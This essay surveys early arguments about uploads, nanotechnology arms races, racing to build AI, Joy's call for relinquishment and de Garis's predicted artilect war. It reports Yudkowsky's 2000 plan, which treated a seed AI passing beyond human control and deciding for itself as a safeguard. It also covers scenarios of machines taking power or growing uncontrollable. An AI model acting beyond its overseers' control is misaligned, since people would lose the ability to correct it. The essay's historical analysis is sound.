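Hanson compared the arrival of uploads to a dawn, a sharp change after a long and uncertain night. As soon as uploads could earn more than they cost, investment in making them would surge. The growth model has no such turning point, because computers gradually become cheap enough for one job after another. Even so, the change could be quick. In one example, people's advantage over machines is three times as great in the job three-quarters of the way up the scale as in the job one-quarter of the way up. Hanson calculated that machines could then go from doing 25% of job types to 75% in four years if output per person grew by 22% a year.

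How much warning people get would depend on which of three technologies arrived last: cheap computers, brain scanners or good models of brain cells. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expected a broad and predictable transition if cheap computers came last. If the cell models came last, the change would be narrow and would take people by surprise, because a discovery could make uploads possible when the scanners and cheap computers already existed.

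This is why Hanson opposed delay. Like Vinge, he did not expect bans to hold, and he added that even a world government might miss secret copying. Computers would keep improving during a delay, so the first uploads would be cheaper and faster when they came. A few dozen early ones might fill almost every kind of job before anyone else could compete. A more sudden change would also carry more risk of military and social instability. Hanson therefore wanted to speed up research on uploading, and his 2016 book still recommended faster progress on cell models. He did not weigh the added suddenness against the time a delay would give governments to spread ownership and write laws for copies.

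### Ownership, taxes and revolt

Hanson argued that uploads could make almost everyone better off, because total wealth would rise. People who owned property, or shares in firms that lent money to uploads, could stop working and still grow richer. He advised readers to diversify by buying mutual funds and trading part of their future wages for other assets. People have to buy this insurance early, since investors will pay little for a share of wages they expect to collapse. It also doesn't help people whose wages barely feed them now. In MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he said that "collectively, humans are rich", which could be true even if many individual humans had nothing.

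If voters demanded action, Hanson preferred taxing uploads and compensating the losers to banning copies. He noted that, counted per mind, this tax would awkwardly take from the poor and give to the relatively rich. James Hughes, a bioethicist, thought Hanson far too grudging about redistribution. Hanson and Hughes (2007), in *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"*, argued over who would be rich and who would be poor. Hughes wanted a basic income, limits on copying and laws to protect uploads at work, such as a rule reserving 30% of their computing time for themselves. Hanson asked whom Hughes would tax. A clan of a million copies might be very rich in total while each copy was nearly destitute, and an unemployed human might have a far higher income than any of the copies but also far higher needs. Hughes admitted that he had no answer for the clans, but he did not think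 he needed one to favour a roughly equal society.

Hanson's strongest reply was that a minimum wage for uploads would be hard to enforce. Suppose that hardware for an upload costs 1 dollar a year and the legal minimum wage is 100 dollars a year. A businessman who needs 10,000 workers can pay them a million dollars, or secretly run 10,000 copies of himself for 10,000 dollars, and his copies won't report him. To stop him, inspectors would have to check every computer in the world that could run an upload efficiently. Hughes agreed that this would require global governance, but he did not see that as a reason to give up, and he expected better technology to make inspection cheaper.

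Uploads might also seize everyone's property and refuse to repay their loans. In 1994 Hanson thought this unlikely if they were part of ordinary society. He compared them to short people, who could kill all the tall people but have tall friends and would worry about which group might be next. Groups that live apart fight more often, so he warned against banishing uploads to space or the sea, treating them as property, or taxing them especially heavily.

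Hanson's later picture of the em world fits this advice badly. Ems crowd into a few hot, dense cities, and a typical one thinks a thousand times faster than a human. By his own reasoning, such separation makes violence more likely. He suggested that ems might treat humans as workers today treat retirees, whom they rarely kill or rob. But he expected the em era to last only a year or two, which a typical em would experience as one or two thousand years. Human property would have to remain safe that long among beings who no longer needed human labour.

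### Whether the copies gain

Hanson does not call this future a catastrophe, mainly because he counts the copies as people. He told Hughes that creating someone whose life is worth living is a good thing, and that he was glad others had created him. A policy that raised uploads' wages by preventing most of them from existing would therefore cause a very large loss. Philosophers use the term "the repugnant conclusion" for the view that a huge population with lives barely worth living could be better than a small, happy one. Hanson said it had never seemed repugnant to him. Hughes replied that only existing people have rights, and that nobody has a duty to create more.

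Hanson also expected em lives to be better than their wages suggest. Ems would not go hungry or fall ill, and they would spend their leisure in beautiful virtual worlds. They might work 12 hours a day, but most would be copies of people who liked working. Hanson accepted that many readers would dislike the ems' values. He asked those readers to consider the em world from the ems' point of view before disowning them as descendants. He thought em habits might be no stranger to us than ours would be to our ancestors.

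Hanson had pointed out that most humans, and almost all animals, have lived near subsistence. Caplan replied in Econlib that no parent would feel better on hearing that their child faced the fate of almost every animal that ever lived. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* expresses doubt that copies made for a few hours' work would accept being ended, since each would have the mind of a whole person. A lawyer who agrees to be copied can judge her copy's wishes well at the moment of copying, but only the copy faces deletion that evening.

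The blogger Scott Alexander raised a more serious problem in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016). Hanson allowed for small adjustments to em minds, but Alexander thought competition would push these much further than Hanson supposed. Employers could keep a worker on the equivalent of a stimulant all day, or control her sense of reward, until she could want nothing except her task. Her contentment would then be poor evidence that her life was going well. Alexander feared that the economy might eventually consist of companies producing goods only for one another, with nobody left to enjoy them. Hughes had already called the 1994 scenario an existential risk, a version of runaway AI with "individual viral egos" in place of a single machine. Neither fear requires a misspecified goal, since employers get the workers they want and the loss comes from what competition makes employers want.

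### Whether uploads come before AI

Alexander also doubted that uploads would come first. Hanson expected them within about a century. He had informally asked AI researchers how far their own fields had come towards human ability in twenty years, and they typically answered 5 to 10% of the way. He concluded that AI would need several centuries. Alexander replied that larger surveys of AI researchers gave estimates of less than fifty years, and that Hanson had not asked neuroscientists the same question. He added that engineers rarely wait to understand biology, since the Wright brothers' aeroplane, for example, did not flap its wings. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, published on Overcoming Bias, Hanson answered that Alexander accepted almost all of the book's main analysis, and that he himself claimed less expertise on how likely the scenario was.

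Events since then have favoured Alexander. By 2026 employers were using language models for work that educated people used to do, and nobody had made a working copy of a human mind. The wage argument still holds, because it requires only workers that owners can copy for the price of hardware. Hanson's growth model covers artificial minds as well as uploads, and in 1994 he gave the same financial advice for both. His moral defence is harder to extend to artificial minds. An upload inherits a person's capacity to enjoy life, so its existence may count as a gain even when its wages are tiny. If the copied workers are programs that feel nothing, only the humans who own them or receive a share of their output can gain.

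## War with nanotechnology, and the case for building AI first

Hanson wanted to speed up one technology so that its arrival would cause less disruption. Around 2000, Yudkowsky and Bostrom wanted AI soon because they feared that people would wipe themselves out with molecular nanotechnology, the projected ability to build objects atom by atom with machines that can also copy themselves. They thought a superintelligence might prevent this if it came first.

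Eric Drexler had made the idea famous in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He imagined "assemblers", molecule-sized machines that could build many kinds of things, including more assemblers. If their number doubled with each round of copying, one assembler would become about a billion after 30 rounds. The best-known danger was an accident in which the copying never stopped and the machines turned everything within reach into "grey goo".

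Yudkowsky worried more about weapons than about accidents. In *Re: Major Technologies*, an email to the Extropians list, Yudkowsky (1999) allowed that defences might stop malfunctioning assemblers but thought military assemblers would win "every single time". Seven months later, in *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading*, he guessed that such weapons would arrive three months after the first working nanotechnology, and shields against accidental goo a year after it. He expected no shield against the weapons. The only "halfway sane" analysis he had seen was a paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland.

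### Why deterrence might fail

In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud (1997) argued that a confrontation between countries with self-copying factories would fail two tests of stability that strategists had developed during the Cold War. An arms race is stable if a country gains little by building faster, because its rival will match it. A crisis is stable if a country gains little by striking first, because the victim can still hit back.

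He thought an assembler might copy itself in as little as 15 minutes. A country could then build as many weapons as its supplies of matter and energy allowed, perhaps within a day. Each 15-minute delay would roughly double the leader's advantage, so a country that started an hour late would have one weapon for every sixteen on the other side. The gap would close once both countries ran short of materials, but the leader might attack before then. A government that merely suspected its rival of starting would have to start too, with no time for diplomacy.

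Striking first would bring the greatest advantage at sea and in space. Missile submarines had stabilized the Cold War because nobody could find them all. If countries filled the oceans with tiny sensors and weapons, nothing as large as a submarine could hide, and opposing forces would be intermingled everywhere. An attacker could strike everywhere at once, while the victim's forces would need time to pass on a warning. The attacker's advantage would increase as the distance between the weapons shrank.

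Nuclear weapons might no longer prevent such a war. Assemblers could dig shelters for a whole population and produce interceptors in almost any number. Sabotage devices the size of insects could creep into another country and disable its missiles. Governments have traditionally tolerated spying in peacetime, but a country that found these devices might get no further warning before an attack.

Gubrud conceded that a threatened nuclear power could respond by building more warheads, perhaps millions of them with the new technology, and that these ought to deter an attack. His argument therefore doesn't fully support his conclusion that deterrence would become obsolete. He gave good reasons to expect battles between fleets of small machines, but destroying a country's fleet would not destroy the country, which might still have its warheads. He doubted that commanders would stay calm enough to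 keep attacks on fleets separate from attacks on countries.

He also expected countries to have more to fight about. Local factories would replace foreign trade, removing a shared interest in peace, just as the oceans, Antarctica and space became worth occupying. IEET's *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology* later argued similarly that countries able to make everything themselves have less incentive to stay on good terms. Such a war could happen even if every weapon worked as its owner intended.

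Gubrud proposed a single international security system, with inspectors in every country and a ban on weapons in orbit. He thought inspectors could check whether countries were keeping a promise not to mass-produce weapons or prepare factories to make them. This would work best in the early years, when assemblers would probably need vats of fluid or other special facilities. Later assemblers might not need them, and a country that had no weapons during an inspection could have an arsenal the next day. Bill Joy, who shared Gubrud's fear, wanted people to give up some of the research altogether.

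The paper treats AI as a second route to the same crisis. In wartime, people limit how much a country can produce, because they tire, make mistakes and sometimes refuse to fight. Machines that could replace them in factories and armies would remove those limits even if assemblers proved impossible. Gubrud thought the worst case was for nanotechnology to arrive with or after advanced AI, because the AI would develop the weapons too quickly for anyone to control. If assemblers came early, the world might have more time to get used to them. He therefore had a reason to prefer nanotechnology first, though Yudkowsky used his paper to argue for building AI first.

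### Yudkowsky's race to 2010

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) named nanotechnology as the technology most likely to wipe out humanity, and AI as the best way to prevent that outcome. He proposed building a seed AI, a program that would start out less capable than a human but improve itself until it surpassed humans. He was 20 and meant to devote his life to the project.

To find his deadline, he estimated when each technology would arrive if progress continued at its current rate without help from other breakthroughs. He gave nanotechnology an even chance of arriving by 2010. His dates for AI and uploading were 2020 and 2040. AI was ten years behind nanotechnology, a gap he thought money and programmers could close. Uploading was thirty years behind and much harder to speed up. He set 2010 as the target for the seed AI and said 2005 would be better.

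He thought a small team could not work fast enough, so he wanted volunteers to develop the core software openly and companies to build an industry on it, as they had with the Web. He argued that supporters should resist attempts to regulate AI, or evade the rules if resistance failed. He did not think people were in a position to be "picky, at all" about what kind of Singularity they got.

Yudkowsky's plan had a strict deadline, but his account of the war was vague. He expected armies to seize nanotechnology, use it for blackmail or attack, and perhaps provoke nuclear strikes from frightened rivals. But he admitted that he found it hard to picture the descent into chaos in detail, and could find no explanation of what nanotechnology would be able to do at each stage. He saw "a significant probability" of extinction but did not show how the war would kill the last survivors.

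He also made plans in case nanotechnology arrived before AI. One was to design space stations where a remnant of humanity could live. He put more hope in designing a cruder seed AI in advance and running it on the immensely powerful computers that assemblers could build. It would make up for limited intelligence with a wider search, as the chess computer Deep Blue did when it examined vast numbers of moves to beat a much cleverer opponent.

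A subscriber using the name den Otter objected that AI would be the more formidable weapon. He argued that goo is stupid and people might trick or avoid it, whereas a superintelligence could keep inventing ways around their defences. Yudkowsky replied that a person is equally dead whether shot or nuked, and that the difference that mattered to him was that an AI "can have a conscience".

He did worry that people might abuse an AI, and admitted he might not worry enough. He hoped a hard takeoff would limit the danger. The early versions would be too weak to make good weapons, the finished mind would be too intelligent for anyone to control, and the stages in between would pass quickly. According to the Plan, the finished mind would "decide what to do next". Because he feared human misuse, he saw this loss of human control as protection.

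### One danger or two

In 1988 Moravec defended building intelligent machines as protection against plagues and asteroids. In a passage quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, he reasoned that larger disasters, such as the expansion of the sun, happen less often, so a culture that grows fast enough can stay ahead of them and has some chance of surviving forever.

The mathematics behind this is sound. If a culture faces a 10% risk of extinction every century, its chance of lasting ten centuries is 35%, and its chance of lasting forever is zero. If growth halves the risk each century, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, its chance of lasting forever is about 81%. But a delay of a few decades adds almost nothing to the danger from the sun or asteroids, so Moravec's argument lacked a reason to hurry, which nanotechnology provided.

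Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) argues that it would be safer to develop superintelligence before nanotechnology. He reasons that if superintelligence is possible, someone will probably build it eventually, so humanity will have to face its risks either way. A successful superintelligence could then protect people from nanotechnology in the hands of armies or terrorists, whereas if nanotechnology came first, humanity would have to survive both dangers.

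Bostrom gave no numbers, but a simple calculation illustrates his argument. Let *n* be the chance that nanotechnology destroys humanity if it comes first, and *a* the chance that superintelligence does. If AI comes first, the chance of survival is 1 − *a*. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity must survive both, so the chance is (1 − *n*)(1 − *a*). With *n* = 0.3 and *a* = 0.2, the chance of survival is 80% if AI comes first and 56% if nanotechnology does.

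This comparison assumes that the AI is equally safe either way. Suppose instead that hurrying to build AI first raises the risk from AI to *h*. Hurrying then makes survival less likely if 1 − *h* is less than (1 − *n*)(1 − *a*), or equivalently if *h* is greater than *a* + *n* − *an*. With the same numbers, the threshold is 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.06 = 0.44, so hurrying could more than double the risk from AI and still be worthwhile. Above that threshold, it would be better to let nanotechnology come first and build the AI carefully afterwards.

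Bostrom advised building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". These aims conflict if care takes time, and he did not say how to balance them. He gave examples of what carelessness could lead to, including a superintelligence that turns the Earth into paperclip factories.

### How much haste the argument allows

The threshold depends on several assumptions. The table changes one at a time and leaves the other numbers as they were.

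| Assumption | AI risk above which hurrying does more harm than good |
|---|---|
| A safe superintelligence removes the whole risk from nanotechnology | 44% |
| It leaves a 10% risk | 38% |
| Hurrying has only an even chance of getting AI finished first | 34% |
| People who survive nanotechnology never build AI, or learn to build it with no risk | 30% |
| The risk from nanotechnology is 5% instead of 30% | 24% |

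The first assumption requires a very powerful superintelligence. Bostrom thought the first superintelligence might have no rival and might invent weapons that could safely disarm a nuclear power. To remove the danger entirely, it would have to become a singleton, a single decision-making power at the top of the world order that no rival could check. If it only advised its owners, the countries in Gubrud's paper would still be competing. Their arms race might even start sooner, since Bostrom expected a superintelligence to develop nanotechnology quickly.

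Rushing to build AI first can also fail. A project that cuts corners may still finish after nanotechnology arrives, and people would then face the dangers of nanotechnology followed by an unsafe AI. Shulman (2011) pointed out that a lead in AI could bring overwhelming military advantage, which gives states a reason to pursue even very dangerous research. One group's attempt to build AI before nanotechnology could therefore prompt other governments to react and start the kind of arms race that Vinge feared.

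The order in which the two technologies arrive might also change the risk from AI. People who had survived nanotechnology might already have built Gubrud's security system and could use it to supervise AI laboratories, which strengthens the case for waiting to build AI. But the cheap computers Yudkowsky hoped to use for his cruder seed AI would also be available to careless builders, which weakens that case.

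Nanotechnology has developed more slowly than predicted. Kosal reported in *Military Applications of Nanotechnology* that the predicted class of weapons that would transform world politics "remains to be realized". By 2026, sixteen years after Yudkowsky's deadline, nobody had built a general-purpose assembler that could copy itself, while AI had advanced rapidly. If nanotechnology is much further off than AI, AI will come first without any special effort. Any extra risk from hurrying to build AI would then bring no benefit, however dangerous nanotechnology might eventually be.

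### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky gave up the race because he changed his view of AI, years before his deadline passed. In January 1999 he had thought that keeping a seed AI sane mostly meant "not doing stupid things". In the Plan he doubted that it mattered whether a mature mind had started as a human baby or a baby AI. By 2001 he was writing about Friendly AI, his term for a superintelligence whose goals are and stay good for humanity. He still presented Friendly AI as a precaution, and was not sure that a superintelligence could fill the universe with paperclips.

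In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he traced the change to a science fiction story he was trying to write. In the story, a physical effect forced certain outcomes, although it had no mind and had not evolved. He had been contrasting human intelligence with natural selection, and the effect gave him a third thing to compare with them. He realised that all three steer the future into a small part of what is possible. He called anything that does this an "optimization process".

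This way of thinking removed the human associations of the word "goal". People tend to imagine that a mind with a goal could also judge the goal, or notice that its programmers had meant something else. Yudkowsky now pictured a machine that uses a model to link possible actions to outcomes, scores the outcomes with a rule called a "utility function", and takes whichever action leads to the best score. With a different rule, the same machine would pursue different outcomes just as effectively, and its intelligence would not make it choose a better rule.

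He then looked back at an AI goal system he had designed in 1997 and concluded that it would certainly have wiped out humanity. It would have turned everything it could reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use. An agent collects such things as means to other goals, but his design would have kept collecting them without any further purpose. In the arithmetic above, the risk from this design was close to 100%, so finishing it before nanotechnology would not have saved anyone.

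In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that he then had to stop, say "I'm not ready," and admit that he did not yet know how to build a safe AI. LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* dates the whole change to roughly 2000 to 2003. Yudkowsky was unsure of the order of events and even the year, and he was writing about five years later, so hindsight may have made the moment of insight seem neater than it was. The Plan, however, dates from the earlier period and shows how differently he thought then.

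Yudkowsky's insight shows that a powerful machine could have a disastrous goal, but not how often careful programmers would give it one. On that question he relied partly on his own experience of missing a fatal flaw for six years despite thinking about little else. One person's mistake is weak evidence about a whole profession, though it does show that confidence in a design is a poor guide to its safety. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* presents evidence that he made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction at each stage of his career. That record is a reason for caution about his later certainty as well as his earlier plan.

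The argument about haste returned in the comments on the 2008 post, this time with reckless AI builders as the threat instead of nanotechnology. Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, thought that solving the safety problem first would take longer than building a powerful AI, so a cautious group would probably lose the race and have no effect on the future. Vladimir Nesov, another reader, answered that there is no point in building AI faster unless the plan leads to a good outcome. Yudkowsky agreed and said that a researcher has to forget the rivals and the time pressure to see what the problem requires.

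Carl Shulman took a position between them. He accepted that cutting precautions to beat a more reckless competitor could be right in principle, but warned that people apply the argument in a biased way. In an invented example, a careful project has a 10% risk of disaster and a 20% chance of finishing first, while a hurried version has a 40% risk and a 60% chance of finishing first. If a rival's AI has a 60% risk, humanity's chance of survival is 50% with the careful project and 52% with the hurried one. If the rival's risk is 50%, the chances are 58% and 56%, so the careful project is better. A team that estimated the rival's risk at 60% when it was really 50% would choose the more dangerous course, believing it was safer.

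## Joy and de Garis: dangerous knowledge and a war over AI

Yudkowsky and Bostrom wanted AI to arrive before someone misused nanotechnology, whereas Bill Joy wanted people to give up part of the research on both. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) warned *Wired* readers that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could drive humanity to extinction. He was chief scientist of Sun Microsystems and had helped create the Java programming language, so the warning came from inside the computer industry and attracted wide attention.

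Joy's unease began in the autumn of 1998, when Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book. He was most troubled by a passage in it by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", that described a future in which machines do all the work. Kaczynski's bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy thought him criminally insane but saw some merit in his reasoning. The essay combines that reasoning with two other arguments, and each describes a different way for things to go wrong.

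### Joy's three arguments

Joy was most afraid of what a few people could do with the right knowledge. Building a nuclear weapon took rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to be large. He expected the new technologies to need neither rare materials nor large facilities. Anyone who understood them might cause "knowledge-enabled mass destruction", perhaps with a single release, because engineered organisms and tiny robots could copy themselves. He recalled the novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist avenges his murdered family by releasing a contagious disease. Companies were developing these techniques for profit, whereas governments had kept most earlier weapons research in their own laboratories.

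The risk of a release grows with the number of people able to cause one. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 laboratories could make such a plague, and that each has a one in ten million chance of releasing it in a given year. The chance of a release within a century is about 1%. If cheaper equipment raises the number of laboratories to 100,000, the chance rises to about 63%, even if nobody becomes more careless or malicious. This danger could arise without a superintelligence or a misspecified goal, but only if mass destruction is as easy as Joy supposed. A person who knows how a pathogen works may still fail to produce it, keep it alive or spread it.

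Joy took up Kaczynski's argument that people could gradually become dependent on machines, without handing over power in one step or having the machines seize it. People would let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better. Eventually the decisions that keep society running would become too complex for people to make, and by then turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". Cade had described a similar trap in 1966, but in his version rivalry forced governments into it, while Kaczynski's could happen without any rivals.

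Kaczynski explains how people might lose control, but not what would happen next, which he thought impossible to guess. Dependence on machines may not be enough to cause this loss of control. A modern city can't safely switch off its electricity for a month, yet its engineers still control the system because they understand the parts and can replace them one at a time. To lose control in the way Kaczynski describes, people must also become unable to judge or replace individual machines.

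For his third argument, Joy quoted Moravec on competition between species. Moravec wrote that after the Isthmus of Panama rose and joined North and South America, mammals from the north wiped out almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec thought robots would do the same to people in a completely free market, where robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. Joy thought an intelligent robot might be possible by 2030, and that it would then be "only a small step" to a robot species that made improved copies of itself.

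Unlike the marsupials of South America, humans can own property. People who own land or shares would grow richer as robot industries bid up prices, much like the property owners in Hanson's economy of uploads. Competition would ruin only those with nothing to sell but their labour, unless the owners also lost their property. Moravec expected taxes on robot industries to support people "in high style", perhaps for a long while. His scenario therefore depends on whether governments can keep taxing machines far more capable than the governments themselves.

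### Giving up research

Joy considered two other ways to escape these dangers. One was to settle space, but most people would stay behind, and the dangers might follow those who left. The other was to build defences. Drexler had proposed a shield of tiny machines that would act as an immune system for the natural world. Joy replied that immune systems sometimes attack the body they protect, and that this one might attack all life on Earth.

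Joy concluded that the only realistic choice was "relinquishment", which meant limiting the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. Vinge had argued that competition would defeat any ban. Joy's best evidence against this was the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries. The weapons would be hard to create but easy to copy, so American research might eventually arm terrorists and hostile states, leaving the country less safe. International treaties banned biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993.

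Joy cited the history of nuclear weapons as a warning against waiting too long. The Manhattan Project began out of fear of a German bomb but continued after Germany's defeat, which he attributed largely to momentum. In 1946 the United States submitted a plan for international control to the United Nations, which never adopted it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

The biological precedent is limited. Countries gave up germ weapons, which had little commercial value, but kept microbiology, and the Soviet Union went on making the weapons in secret after signing the 1972 treaty. Joy admitted that enforcement would be harder for the new technologies. Inspectors could detect nuclear tests and radioactivity, and could mostly tell military from commercial work. Policing genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would require access to private laboratories and computers on an unprecedented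 scale, threatening privacy and trade secrets. Joy also wanted scientists to adopt a code like the Hippocratic oath and to expose violations even if they would suffer greatly for it.

Joy did not say exactly which research should stop. The computer scientist Michael Dertouzos, excerpted in Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, pointed out that people still can't agree whether cars have been good for society. Joy was asking them to make such judgements before an invention existed. Some cases are easier to judge than cars, such as a recipe for an unstoppable plague, which is clearly dangerous. But the dangers of early research are seldom so clear, and the same experiment may lead to a vaccine or a weapon.

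### Whether society can steer technology

In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher at Berkeley, argued that Joy had overlooked how governments, courts, protesters and customers redirect technology as it develops. For example, enthusiasts in the 1950s expected a small nuclear power plant in every home, but accidents, regulation and protest slowed the industry to a crawl.

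Brown and Duguid (2001) noted in *Don't Count Society Out* that as late as 1974, experts predicted 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century, but only about 100 were operating when the century ended. Genetically modified crops had also seemed unstoppable until consumers and regulators resisted them. The company that licensed StarLink maize earned less than $1 million from it, then faced costs of hundreds of millions because the maize had contaminated other crops.

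These examples involve products that companies sell openly. Protests and boycotts can hold back power stations and foods, but they can't stop someone who works in secret and has nothing to sell. India and Pakistan acquired nuclear weapons while public opposition was holding back nuclear power. The reply therefore answers Joy's fears about commercial robots better than his fears about terrorists.

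Brown and Duguid responded more directly to the danger of self-copying machines by arguing that anything that copies itself depends on its surroundings, so people can often limit it by changing them. A virus that kills its hosts too quickly destroys its own means of spreading, and early artificial replicators would work only in carefully controlled conditions. Malthus mistakenly ignored such limits and adjustments. By his reckoning, the human population would have grown 256-fold by 2000, but it grew about sixfold. The argument is reassuring about grey goo, because nobody has to provide the conditions it would need. But an engineered disease already has a suitable environment in human bodies, and could kill a great many people before it died out.

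They were also confident that robots posed little threat. They wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with the learning abilities, language and common sense of a five-year-old. At a robotics conference in 2000, experts had rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace people at zero on a scale of zero to five. The arrival of language models has since made this confidence look misplaced.

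Their wider argument would hold even if robots became intelligent. They called some prophets "self-unfulfilling" because people who hear a warning may act to prevent the disaster, and they hoped Joy would be one of these prophets. If they are right, no one could tell from the absence of a catastrophe alone whether Joy exaggerated or people listened. They also thought it was too weak a remedy for individual scientists to refuse to do the research, and called for new institutions. But Joy had asked for treaties and inspections as well as acts of conscience, and Monsanto had already suspended research on sterile seeds under public pressure. Both sides thus accepted that people could give up some research, and differed mainly over how much and how.

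### Whether a partial ban would make things worse

Max More thought trying to give up these technologies would be dangerous. In Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he argued that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies with such large medical, economic and military benefits. The world had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though they are relatively easy to detect. He argued that a ban would leave the most hostile people with the best weapons, because only responsible people would obey it. He wanted open societies to speed up their research and develop defences.

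The strength of this objection depends on how likely a ban is to hold. If the risk of catastrophe is *r* without a ban, *s* if everyone obeys one, and *f* if only responsible people do, then trying a ban lowers the overall risk only when its chance of holding is greater than (*f* − *r*)/(*f* − *s*). Joy quoted the philosopher John Leslie's estimate that the risk of human extinction was at least 30%. If *r* is 30% and a successful ban would reduce the risk to 5%, the attempt would need a 17% chance of success to be worthwhile if failure raised the risk to 35%, and a 44% chance if failure raised it to 50%.

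More put the chance that a ban would succeed at "practically zero". If he is right, any added risk from a failed ban would be enough to reject it. Joy can answer that More's own plan may also fail, because it needs defenders to keep up with every new weapon. Joy had argued that they would be too late or would create new dangers.

More also took into account the people who would die waiting for cures, and called ageing and death the "serial extinction of humanity". He wrote that even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, it might not be the most ethical choice, because he valued the search for knowledge and progress more than mere survival. Better estimates of the danger would not settle that disagreement. But valuing the search is an odd reason to accept a higher risk of extinction, since extinction would end the search too.

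Despite his reputation for optimism, Kurzweil (2000) shared many of Joy's fears in *Promise and Peril* and said he often defended them against sceptics. But he objected to giving up whole fields. He argued that nanotechnology was the result of countless separate efforts to make things smaller, so there was no single project to cancel. A broad ban, he said, would drive the work underground, where only the least responsible people would do it.

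Kurzweil preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment. For instance, engineers could agree not to build machines that copy themselves in a natural environment. They could also make every replicator fetch its copying instructions from a secure central server, whose operators could stop the copying by withholding them. This design would prevent many accidents, but an attacker would leave out the server. Max More admitted that less cautious developers would refuse even these narrow limits. Kurzweil's examples also dealt only with nanotechnology, and he offered no similar rule for machines more intelligent than people.

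Kurzweil took some comfort from how people had handled computer viruses. Defences had improved along with the viruses, and he estimated the damage at less than a tenth of 1% of the benefit from the computers and networks that carried them. He expected people to respond far more vigorously to something lethal. But people might not survive even one failure to stop a sufficiently deadly plague, so they might not get the chance to learn from thousands of small failures, as defenders of computer networks can.

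### De Garis's two camps

Joy worried that nobody would stop the research in time, while Hugo de Garis worried about the conflict that trying to stop it would cause. De Garis had already predicted in a 1989 essay, *The 21st. Century Artilect* (de Garis, 1990), that machines with artificial brains would become the main issue in world politics. He called the most powerful of them "artilects", short for artificial intellects. In *The Artilect War* (de Garis, 2001), a manuscript he published as a book in 2005, he predicted that the dispute over stopping the research would probably lead to a war late in the 21st century and kill billions of people.

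De Garis named the two sides Cosmists and Terrans. Cosmists would want to build artilects and see this almost as a religious duty, the next step in evolution. Terrans would want to prevent it, because artilects might come to see people as pests. De Garis, who built artificial brains for a living, felt he belonged to both sides. De Garis (2001), in *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, wrote that never creating artilects would be a greater tragedy than human extinction. Yet he raised the alarm so that people could stop the builders if they chose. He wanted research to continue for another 30 years or so, because the early machines would be very useful.

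In his 2008 paper *The Artilect War*, which has the same title as his book, de Garis described how the war might start. Household robots become more intelligent every year until their owners become frightened. Political parties form around the issue, and extremists assassinate company heads and sabotage robot factories. The Terrans know they must act before the artilects are too powerful to defeat. They seize control of a world government and begin to exterminate the Cosmists, who have been expecting this and fight back.

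De Garis based his claims about the machines on hardware. He estimated that the brain has 10¹¹ neurons, each with 10⁴ connections that signal up to ten times a second, which gives 10¹⁶ operations a second. A computer the size of an asteroid that stored one bit on each atom might manage 10⁵², or 10³⁶ times as many. He admitted that speed is not intelligence, and that the supercomputers of 2008 were close to the brain's speed without being intelligent. For the war to happen, people would only need to believe that the machines could defeat them, whether or not these estimates are right.

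### Whether the war would follow

De Garis had good reason to think that nobody could prove an artilect safe. He made his own circuits by "evolutionary engineering", in which a program varies a design, tests only how the results behave, keeps the best and repeats. He usually didn't try to understand how the successful circuits worked. He expected people to build artilects the same way, so their makers would be unable to predict the machines' behaviour from their structure. Factory tests might not help, because a machine could become uncontrollable during the test. The Terrans would conclude that the only way to eliminate the risk was to never build an artilect.

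But a person can want zero risk without being willing to kill for it. The Terrans justify war by comparing a few million deaths with the loss of everyone. In a world of 8 billion people, killing 8 million to prevent extinction would save lives on average if the risk of extinction were above 0.1%. If the war killed 4 billion, the risk would have to be above 50%. In de Garis's scenario, the Terrans plan for a war that kills millions, but it kills billions. Yet he expected each side to follow the other's arguments and preparations closely, so the Terrans should know that the Cosmists are armed. They might attack anyway if they thought extinction almost certain, or if they counted the people who would never be born.

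De Garis thought that no compromise would last. One possibility was for the Cosmists to escape into space. Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, summarised an interview in which de Garis pictured this, and noted that Moravec expected a similar separation to bring stability for a time. In the 2001 manuscript, the Terrans threaten to destroy such colonies with nuclear weapons because the artilects could always return. Another was for people to become artilects themselves by adding machinery to their brains. De Garis replied that a computer the size of a grain of sugar could have trillions of times the brain's capacity, so Terrans would see anyone who added one as an artilect in disguise. The idea would work only if everyone changed at the same rate.

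De Garis gave less attention to a legal limit on machine intelligence, although his imaginary Terrans demand one. They want to monitor everyone who builds artificial brains and imprison or execute those who exceed the limit. Terrans who controlled a world government could enforce it through harsh policing, without a world war or extermination. De Garis compared the dispute he predicted to the one between capitalism and communism, but the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, even though each saw the other as a mortal threat. He could answer that neither country faced a deadline, whereas the Terrans would lose their chance to win once the artilects existed.

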